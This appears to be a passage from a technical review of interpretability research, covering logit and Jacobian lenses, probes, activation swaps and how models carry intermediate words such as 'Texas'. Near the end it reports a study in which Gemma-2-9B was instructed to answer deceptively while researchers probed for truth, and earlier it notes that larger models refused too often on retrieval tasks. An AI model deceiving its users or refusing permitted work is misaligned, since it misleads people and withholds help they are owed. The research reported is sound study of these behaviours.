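Venkatesh tracked the candidate answers layer by layer in the repeated-word counting task. When Llama-3.2-3B had to count ten copies of "apple", the lens showed 14 as the leading number at layer 22, then 10 at layers 24 and 25. A feed-forward block in layer 26 put 14 back in first place, and the model gave that answer. In the 1-billion-parameter version, 10 was among the top five candidates in the last layers but never overtook 8.

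The lens results are better evidence of competition than the probe results. Venkatesh's probes predicted the count almost perfectly from nearly every layer, but each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so these probes, like Shan and colleagues', might have been detecting position. Using filler to make all the prompts the same length would test this.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a harder counting task, in which a model has to give the number of times a letter appears in a word. The correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3, and most models did little better than chance. Probes could still recover letter counts from the early and middle layers. Activation patching showed that some late components, mostly feed-forward blocks, lowered the correct answer's score.

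Datta and colleagues conclude that right and wrong answers compete inside the model and that late layers suppress the right one. Some of this apparent suppression could be a threshold problem, like the one in Villuri and colleagues' logic task. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most questions, and a fixed preference for "1", added in the late layers, would lower the relative scores of "2" and "3" whatever the word was. Fitting one correction for each digit would show how much of the apparent suppression comes from such a preference.

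### How the gap changes during training

The Pythia models are available as copies from many stages of training, so researchers can track when information becomes decodable and when the model starts to answer correctly. In Pythia-1.4B, decodability improved much faster than the answers did. At step 1,000, the model was wrong on 330 of 400 trials, and a probe was right on 75 of those. At the last step, the model was still wrong on 272 trials, but the probe was right on 225 of them.

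Ravulapalli and Chadha also repeated the steering experiment at different stages. The first column of results below comes from a separate set of trials.

| Training step | Errors on which the probe is right | Errors fixed using the correct word | Errors fixed using the probe's word | Errors fixed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 23% | 80% | 19% | 4% |
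| 143,000 | 83% | 89% | 64% | 8% |

By step 8,000, pushing the later layers towards the correct word already worked well. Pushing them towards the probe's choice fixed few errors, because the probe usually chose the wrong word. If the probe was right 23% of the time and a correct push worked 80% of the time, we would expect following the probe to fix about 18% of errors, close to the observed 19%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the results of both kinds of push improved more gradually.

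Further training can narrow the gap between what the internal state holds and what the model answers. Training OLMo-2-7B on example responses cut its errors on the pairing task from 194 to 58 out of 400, while probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. Training can also make an old probe unreliable. While a related model was learning to write code by reinforcement learning, a probe trained at the start lost 15 percentage points of accuracy. Probes retrained along the way lost only 7, so about half of the apparent decline was due to the old probe no longer fitting the model.

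### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Other probes predict whether the model's answer is right, without having to identify the correct answer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) made such predictions for six models answering trivia and exam questions. Their classifiers used internal signals from the first token of the answer and were right about 75% of the time.

How useful the internal signals are depends on the model. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, a classifier using logit-lens features was right 78% of the time, compared with 59% for always predicting the more common outcome. For Gemma 2 9B, the best result was 79%, compared with 74% for the same baseline. In Llama 3 8B, asking the model to rate its own confidence worked as well as any of the internal signals, although this worked poorly in most of the other models.

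Much of the internal signal may also be visible in the output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the signal that probes detected in 14 models. Villuri and colleagues matched or beat probes on free-form answers to their logic problems by using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise from the text alone.

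The apparent advantage of internal signals also depends on the baseline. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, later retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between internal states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions to get a direction. Choosing the answer furthest along this direction beat choosing the one with the highest log-probability by up to 32 percentage points on exam questions. Log-probability was the only output-based method they compared, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

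A probe may also detect that a question is hard for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's states. These probes did about as well on standard tests as probes trained on the first model's own states, possibly because different models tend to get the same questions right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. They identify a class of false answers that standard detectors miss, with internal states that largely overlap those of true answers.

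Internal signals can also help show whether a model is using the text it was given. Liu and colleagues gave models a passage containing the correct answer and a copy altered to contain a wrong one. They computed a score that rises when the answer's final state resembles the passage tokens that received the most attention, and falls when the feed-forward networks contribute more. The correct passage scored higher in 79% of cases. The models' own confidence ratings were higher for the correct passage in only about 20% of cases, though ties counted as failures.

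*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that, in each of 16 models, a linear classifier on one layer could distinguish between sufficient, insufficient and contradictory retrieved documents. The models still often responded badly. Smaller ones tended to answer regardless, larger ones refused too often, and neither group handled contradictions well. Patching the states at those layers changed how the models responded, so the layers influence the response, though the classifier and the model may not rely on exactly the same information.

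## Reading unspoken words in the middle layers: the Jacobian lens

The probes in the previous section could find only what they were trained to find, such as one of eight action words. The logit lens can rank every word in the vocabulary, but its output is often unreadable in the earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which can read more of those layers. When applied to intermediate states, the lens often gives high ranks to words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Replacing one such word with another in those states can change the model's answer.

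The Anthropic researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 50 is halfway through the model.

### From a small change to a list of words

Let hₜ be the state at position t in some layer, and suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers carry this change forward, so the final state at position t, or at any later position t′, shifts by about

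shift at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ) · δ

The matrix in brackets is called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the intermediate state. This is a first-order approximation. It treats the rest of the network as linear, so it is accurate only for small changes. Multiplying the shift in the final state by the unembedding U gives the effect on every token's logit, ignoring the model's final rescaling.

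In a single prompt, these effects depend on what the model is doing at the time. A state that represents France might raise "Paris" if the text asks for a capital and "euro" if it asks for a currency. To find out what a state favours in general, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over many contexts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 texts

Each text was 128 tokens long and resembled the data on which models are trained. This gives one matrix per layer, and the lens applies it before the model's own final step:

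lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

The result ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly a state like h, on average, pushes the model towards producing each one, now or later. Each token's row of UJ is its lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that favours that token.

Leaving out J gives the logit lens. To see the difference, suppose a state has only two numbers, and U uses the first as the score for "legs" and the second as the score for "spider". In a middle layer, the state h is (2, 0). On average, the later layers keep both numbers and add three times the first to the second, so Jh = (2, 6). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "legs" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens gives them 2 and 6.

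### Comparison with the tuned lens

The tuned lens also transforms the state before reading it, but its transformation is trained to predict the model's output. This makes it skip intermediate steps, such as the unstated word "Mars" that the model has to go through to reach the answer "red" in one question.

| Lens | How it transforms the state | What it shows on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
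| Logit lens | not at all | fragments such as "valea" before layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | with a map trained to predict the output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| Jacobian lens | with the average effect on present and future outputs | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate words, and the Jacobian lens found these words most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and much larger on others, such as arithmetic and rhymes. The tuned lens found almost none of the words at positions where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate word disturbed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for that word.

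The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's output. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. But in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage came from a constant that it adds to every state, whatever the input. A good early prediction from the tuned lens about the kind of token that comes next therefore doesn't show that the model has worked anything out.

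### Candidates, counts and intermediate results

In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At the colon just before the name, the lens ranked "Soccer" high, and the model answered "Soccer". Across 14 categories with ten possible answers each, the lens usually ranked the candidates, before the model answered, in much the same order as the model's output scores did, and the agreement was closer in later layers.

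Some of this agreement is built in because the lens measures effects on the output, so values that the model never outputs are a harder test. The researchers told the model to count the characters in each line of a passage silently. At the line break after a line of 40 characters, the lens ranked "forty" highly in the middle layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The state may hold several competing counts, or one approximate count that resembles the lens vectors of several numbers. In Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true line width, depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction.

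Arithmetic gives a clearer sequence. When Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list around layer 71. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and the correct answer, 49, followed in the last layers. A separate patching experiment replaced each value with another, one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, replacing 42 changed it around layer 79, and replacing 49 changed it only in the last few layers.

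The researchers also checked that later steps in Sonnet 4.5's calculation use these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The lens doesn't reveal the whole calculation, though. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition in a form that the lens can't read.

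### Turning a spider into an ant

These replacements use a method that Gurnee and colleagues call a lens-coordinate swap. Their main example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and in the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", the researchers write the state as

h = a · v_spider + b · v_ant + r

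where the two v's are the lens vectors and r is the part of the state perpendicular to both. They then exchange the two amounts:

h′ = b · v_spider + a · v_ant + r

If a was 5 and b was 1, the new state has 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and r is unchanged. When the researchers made this swap at every token position, the model answered 6.

They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

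The lens vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case the swap would just have replaced one answer with another. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has computed the answer.

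Other directions in a state can also represent a spider, but most of them affect the answer less. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers used other prompts that implied each intermediate concept to find a probe direction for it. A combination of 25 lens vectors typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of that direction's variance. Swapping along this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest of the direction. When the researchers held the lens-vector part fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so the effect of the rest also came mostly through the lens vectors. A probe can therefore find a concept in a state using a direction most of which has little influence on the answer.

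One swap can also change several kinds of answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent. Success varied greatly with the type of word. For countries, 42 of 48 swaps made the new answer the model's top choice, while for small numbers none of 48 did. Across all four types tested, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps mostly failed where the original word appeared only weakly in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the state that the lens reads, or may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

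### How many words a state holds

To estimate how much the lens can find in one state, Gurnee and colleagues approximated states as sums of lens vectors with positive weights. They added vectors until another one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 vectors. They use the name J-space for the set of all states that such short sums can produce. The lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the states beyond what random directions explained, so the lens misses most of what the residual stream contains.

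Twenty-five vectors also don't amount to 25 separate facts. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and read the lens at each comma, counting a list word as present if it was among the top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present, or one or two at a single layer, and the number present didn't grow as the list went on. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including animals the model hadn't reached yet, so the lens was showing the category rather than a memory of the items. When the list switched to colours, the animals dropped out within a few words.

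In a long document, then, the state at one position is unlikely to hold many separate facts in a form the lens can read, so attention has to fetch them from earlier positions when the model needs them. Some heads seem to specialise in moving the words that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads whose OV circuits amplify lens vectors without mixing them up, and ablated the top 1% in the middle layers. At the layers most affected, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after they ablated random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

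In another test, the researchers added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message, then asked it to report any inserted thought. Ablating the same heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, but ablating random heads did not reduce it. Compared with a lens readout, this is more direct evidence that attention carries such words from one position to a later one.

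### Where in the model the words are readable

In the first third of the layers, the lens shows little more than noise. From about layer 38, its scores concentrate on a few words, and the same words tend to stay near the top at neighbouring positions. After about layer 92, the top word is usually the next token.

The noise in the early layers could mean that they hold nothing to read or that the lens can't read what they hold. To find evidence that doesn't rely on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the state shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From around layer 38, it usually stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model's processing seems to change at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold readable content that the lens misses.

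### The question changes what the lens shows

The words the lens finds in a passage depend on the model's task. The researchers gave the model the same short passage after each of two questions. The first asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the second asked for that word's part of speech. The model answered both correctly, but words such as "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage after the second question and at none after the first. The results were similar for verb tense and British spelling. The model used the property in both cases, but the lens could read the property's name mainly when the question asked for it.

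This works at the passage's own tokens only because the question came first. In the usual needle test, the question comes after the passage, so any such change has to happen at the question or later.

A word appearing in the lens also doesn't prove that the passage has the property the word names. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also tested a probe for Python code after removing the part of it that lens vectors could explain. This probe hardly responded to the JavaScript, but real Python code activated it. Mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear in the lens on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

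### Readable in every task, used only in some

The Spanish-passage experiment tests whether a model uses a word that the lens shows. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on passages whose language was obvious but never stated. At the question's tokens, they swapped the lens vector for the correct language with the vector for another language. The following results are for a Spanish passage and a swap to French.

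| Task | Is "Spanish" readable? | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | yes | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | yes | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | yes | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | yes | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name was about equally readable through the lens in all four conditions. The swap changed nearly every answer that involved naming the language or reasoning from it, but barely affected the other two tasks. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the lens alone which answers depended on the name.

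However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the unchanged states of the Spanish text when continuing the passage. The result shows that the model can write Spanish without the word's lens vector at the question's tokens, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses that vector elsewhere.

In a related experiment, the lens revealed the information in only some tasks. To continue text with fixed line breaks, a model has to track how wide each line is. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a passage, the lens showed no numbers, yet the model broke the line in about the right place. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although it output no number.

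The researchers then swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The answer 46 became 65, and the answer "F" became "S", but the line break didn't move. The lens had shown no numbers in the line-break case, so the swap had little to exchange. The absence of numbers is therefore stronger evidence than the unmoved line break that the model can use a line's width without representing it as a number word.

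A word can also have different uses in different layers. In one test, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either France or a different country. Removing the lens vector for "France" in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, which depended on later layers. But when asked to name a different country, the model said "France" about five times as often as before.

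### Which reading tasks survive without the words

To see more generally which abilities depend on lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at every token position and varied how many layers this covered. They left in place the vectors for the unmodified model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just delete the answer.

Even over the widest range, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at extracting answers from passages in the SQuAD benchmark, answering multiple-choice exam questions and judging sentiment. But its scores for summarising, translating and answering trivia questions fell well below those of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, and its accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. Its scores on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

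The contrast fits the experiments on retrieval heads. A model can apparently find and copy a span from a passage without the words that the lens reads, but it often can't infer something from the span without them. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers spared the likely next tokens, which helps a task more if its answer is already among them, as it may be when the model copies. That can't explain the whole difference, because they spared the likely answers to two-step questions as well.

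The ablation removed only ten vectors at each position, while the typical state had about 25, so the model may have used some of the others for the tasks it could still do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, nevertheless describes the ablation as deleting the J-space entirely.

### The "global workspace" dispute

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function to the "workspace" in global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the human brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Similarly, a model can report the words in the J-space, bring words into it on instruction, reason with them and use the same word for many purposes, while routine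 processing goes on without them. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and they don't claim that its architecture matches the brain's.

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. The two neuroscientists helped to develop the neuronal version of the theory, and they also listed several differences from the brain:

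- In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly and completely, which they call ignition. The first draft of the research hadn't shown this in a model.
- People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25. They suspected that the higher figure counted several words for the same idea.
- The theory predicts specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the residual stream.
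- Feedback loops sustain the brain's workspace, but a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last.

Gurnee and colleagues obtained some of their results after that draft, and these partly answer the first two points. Blending country names produced an abrupt switch, and the word lists reduced 25 vectors to a handful of separate ideas. They also told a model to copy a sentence while silently doing arithmetic. The arithmetic answer appeared among the lens's top five words 95% of the time, but this fell to 72% when they added a second silent task, such as concentrating on citrus fruits. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those in people. They also note that successive layers might function like a feedback loop, and that a model rereads every token it writes.

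Anthropic published the comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

Another difference matters more for long documents: human working memory loses its contents within seconds, but a transformer's attention can return to the states of any earlier token it can read. The J-space at each position can therefore be small without limiting how much of the document the model can use. The swaps and ablations support the claim that lens vectors carry intermediate results to many later operations, whether or not "global workspace" is the right name.

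### Names, phrases and relations

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, a serious limitation in documents full of names, dates and technical terms. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's states just before the word would appear in a set of short passages, then adjusted the average to emphasise what distinguishes that word from others. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German, but swapping those for the first tokens of their names didn't. However, the template lens is built similarly to the tuned lens and sometimes skips to the answer in the same way.

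The list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If "Ann", "Pete", "jam" and "pie" all appear, a reader can't tell who loves what. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens may miss the pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

### What the average hides

Averaging over contexts assumes that one matrix per layer can summarise effects that vary with the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines this assumption mathematically and on Qwen3-8B. It points out that if the states followed a multidimensional bell curve, the average Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the average future final state. Real states depart from that curve, and the remaining layers aren't linear. The errors from both are largest in early layers, far from the output, which could explain why the lens fails there.

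They also measured how strongly each position affects each later one, using the squared size of the Jacobian between them:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ‖²

A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one just after it. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. So although the lens is defined over all future outputs, its readings mainly reflect what the model is about to produce and the influence of those few positions.

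The researchers then built lenses from selected pairs and counted how often a known intermediate word was among the lens's top ten. The counts below cover every combination of layer and prompt position and are averaged over six kinds of task.

| Position pairs in the average | Layer-position combinations showing an intermediate word |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
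| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Only a position's effect on itself | 17.1 |
| Only effects on other positions | 15.0 |

Leaving out the weaker pairs improved results overall, but not on two-step questions. Even a lens built only from each position's effect on itself kept most of the readings. Gurnee and colleagues also found that averaging over only the current token, or only later ones, made little difference in their own models. This makes the lens more robust, but it may also make it poorly suited to information that the model doesn't use until thousands of tokens later.

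### Knowing where to look without knowing the answer

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, used the lens to decide where to apply a probe. They had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, two open-weight models, reason about which way to move on a grid, and collected several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and its translations. For each state, they computed what they call loudness:

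loudness = log Σ lens(h)ᵥ, summing over all direction tokens v

A state is loud if the lens gives these direction tokens a high total probability, whichever direction they name. The researchers trained probes to predict the move the model would choose if they stopped its reasoning at a given position. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained at random positions was right 75% of the time at the loudest positions, compared with 66% at random ones. Accuracy still rose with loudness when they excluded direction words in the text and the tokens around them. Loudness for words about the grid's layout didn't predict the probe's accuracy.

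Yet the lens's rankings barely predicted which move the model would choose. The highest-ranked direction was right 27% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33% in Qwen3.6, compared with 25% for guessing. At these positions, the lens shows that a state is related to direction, and a probe can often recover which direction.

### Evidence from longer texts

Gurnee and colleagues computed the lens from texts of 128 tokens, and most of their prompts were short. The longest texts whose length they report are conversations of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, which they used to study role-play. At the start of the assistant's turn, the lens often showed "fictional" or "disclaimer", although "disclaimer" never appeared in the conversations and "fiction" rarely did. So the lens can give readable results in texts of that length, but this experiment didn't require the model to retrieve a particular fact.

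Dimofte and colleagues worked with much longer texts. Qwen3.6's reasoning had a median length of about 18,000 tokens, and they computed a new lens from 512-token windows in the middle of it, with all the earlier text still available to the model. Loud positions were easier to decode there too. But the text was the model's own reasoning about a small grid, and they tested the probes on only 52 examples.

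None of these experiments measured how readings or the effects of swaps change as a relevant passage moves further from the question. Researchers could test this by placing the sentence about Yuki and the Eiffel Tower at different depths in a long text and asking who has been to Paris. They could check whether the lens shows "Paris" at that sentence, before the model has read the question, and whether swapping "Paris" for another city there changes the answer.

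## An intermediate answer that can be read in two places but is used in one

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swapped words such as "spider" and "ant" at every token position. The swaps showed that the model uses the unspoken word, but not at which token. The lens alone can't identify the token, because it averages over positions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that position matters only when a researcher reads or edits a particular token.

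Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, made such edits one token and one layer at a time. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, an open-weight Google model with 34 layers, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is "Austin", and the unstated intermediate word is "Texas". They call the residual stream vector at one token after one layer a cell.

### Why "Texas" has to travel

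Only the cells at "Dallas" and at the last token, "is", can hold anything that depends on the city. Attention has to carry some information from "Dallas" to "is", but not necessarily the city's name. Before that, the layers at "Dallas" can retrieve the fact that the city is in Texas. They could even compute "Austin", because "the capital of the state containing" comes earlier in the prompt.

Starting the recall at the city token saves layers. If attention fetched only the city's name, the model would have to recall the state and then the capital in the remaining layers. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) suggests that some two-step questions fail because the model finishes the first step too late. Putting a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often corrected the answer.

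Gemma correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, where the intermediate word is a country. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate word, such as "Florida" for Tampa. Zahedi and colleagues used only the questions Gemma got right.

### Where the lenses show the word

At the city token, the Jacobian lens ranked the right state among its top five words from layer 7 in the median US question, and the right country from layer 15. The logit lens did so only from layers 22 and 24, respectively. In the Dallas question, "Texas" was among the top five from layer 6, but "Dallas" stayed in first place until layer 28. A map that prints only the top word in each cell would therefore miss "Texas" for most of the model's depth. Neither lens ever ranked a control state, taken from another question, in the top five at the city token.

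In the median US question, the Jacobian lens showed the state at the last token from layer 23 and the capital from layer 27. The state appeared first in 92% of US questions, as we would expect if the model worked out the state and then the capital. For cities outside the US, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of questions. Zahedi and colleagues note that a memorised direct link from city to capital would produce this pattern.

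### Replacing Texas with California

To test whether the model uses the word, the researchers changed one cell h:

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

Here d_old and d_new are vectors of length one for "Texas" and "California", and s is the strength of the edit. If the cell contains 3 units of the "Texas" direction and s is 4, the edit removes those 3 units and adds 12 units of the "California" direction. The edit succeeds if the model answers "Sacramento".

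| Edit | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, Jacobian-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The 92% figure (of 40 pairs) comes from layer 21, and the 98% figure from layer 18. At the city token, the swap worked about as often as copying in the whole cell from a prompt about a city in the other state or country. Random edits never worked. At a strength of 4, the swap makes "California" much stronger than "Texas" had been, so it might have worked by forcing in a signal that the model doesn't normally use. Copying the whole cell is a useful check on this because the model itself produced that cell.

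The 98% is hard to reconcile with a memorised link from city to capital, because replacing the country should rarely change the answer if the model didn't use it. The order in which words appear at the last token may be a poor guide to how the model found them. For example, the model could work out the capital at the city token and then move the country and the capital to the last token together.

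The logit-lens direction for "Texas" is better for making the model output the word at the edited token, while the Jacobian-lens direction is better for changing what later tokens receive through attention. The two directions overlap little in the middle layers, where their average cosine similarity is 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20. In a separate test, the researchers pushed the last token's cell towards the name of another capital. The logit-lens direction made that name the model's top prediction for at least 90% of questions from layer 7 on, while the Jacobian-lens direction reached that rate only from layer 28.

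### When attention moves the information

The researchers then copied whole cells from a run about Oakland into the run about Dallas. Copying the city token's cell changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the last token's cell had no effect up to layer 24 but changed the answer from layer 25 on. The decisive transfer therefore seems to happen in layer 25, whose attention block reads the cell that layer 24 produced. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff.

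But "Texas" is already readable at the last token from layer 23. Replacing that token's whole cell at layer 23 or 24 doesn't change the answer, presumably because layer 25 still reads the unchanged cell at "Dallas". From layer 25 on, replacing the whole cell changes the answer but swapping only "Texas" doesn't, so something else in the cell must determine the answer by then. That is possibly "Austin", in a form that the lens can't read until a layer or two later.

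Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token, "Dallas". Their experiments do not show whether this last step happens at that token or in the attention heads that read from it.

The copy of "Texas" at the last token still has some effect. Swapping it in the Dallas question made the model answer "California", so the word seems to act there as a candidate answer rather than as an input to the next step. This would also fit the model's tendency to answer "Florida" when asked for the capital.

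### The same pattern in Qwen

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a similar split in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,038 cities in 25 countries. At the last token, a simple classifier could identify the unstated country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on. Replacing that token's whole state changed at most 5% of answers through layer 20, but changed all of them at layer 24.

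At the city's last token, replacing the whole state changed 82% to 84% of answers between layers 4 and 12, 58% at layer 20 and none at layer 24. At three layers, Merin also replaced only a 24-dimensional part of the state that distinguishes the countries. This changed 79% of answers at the city and none at the prompt's last token, while replacing random parts of the same size changed none at either position. The country was therefore readable at the prompt's last token for at least eight layers in which the answer didn't depend on it there.

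*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used a different method to locate the end of this period in the same model. It tested questions such as who leads the country a person is a citizen of. Blocking all attention from layer 24 on to the words that identify the country left at least 90% of the correct answers intact, so the model had already gathered the information it needed from those words by that layer.

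### Brackets: a readable depth and one necessary link

In a small artificial task, researchers can compute every relevant quantity exactly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of nested brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ). To predict a closing bracket, the model has to know the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. It doesn't strictly need to know the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

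Probes could still read the depth. In the harder versions of the task, with 20 to 40 types of bracket, they explained 71% to 89% of its variation. Removing the probe's directions from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy for brackets at least ten positions apart. The researchers also probed the distance between brackets in the nested structure. Removing the two main directions for distance had no effect on accuracy either, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

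The attention head in the second layer, by contrast, gave more than 98% of its weight to the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that one link, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

The model may still use the depth and distance it computes. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last layer, and if they also removed the directions there, the attention block had already found the bracket by then. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the second layer's queries and keys, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Some of that drop may not be specific to depth and distance, because the test removed between 8 and 32 of 64 dimensions and they report no comparison with removing random directions. They think the attention mechanism probably uses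 the depth and distance directions.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the parts of a probe's direction that the model uses from the parts it doesn't. Their probe detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false, and studied its state at layer 20. They had 16,384 features to choose from, supplied by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to split states into features.

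If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the output of a probe with direction w is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

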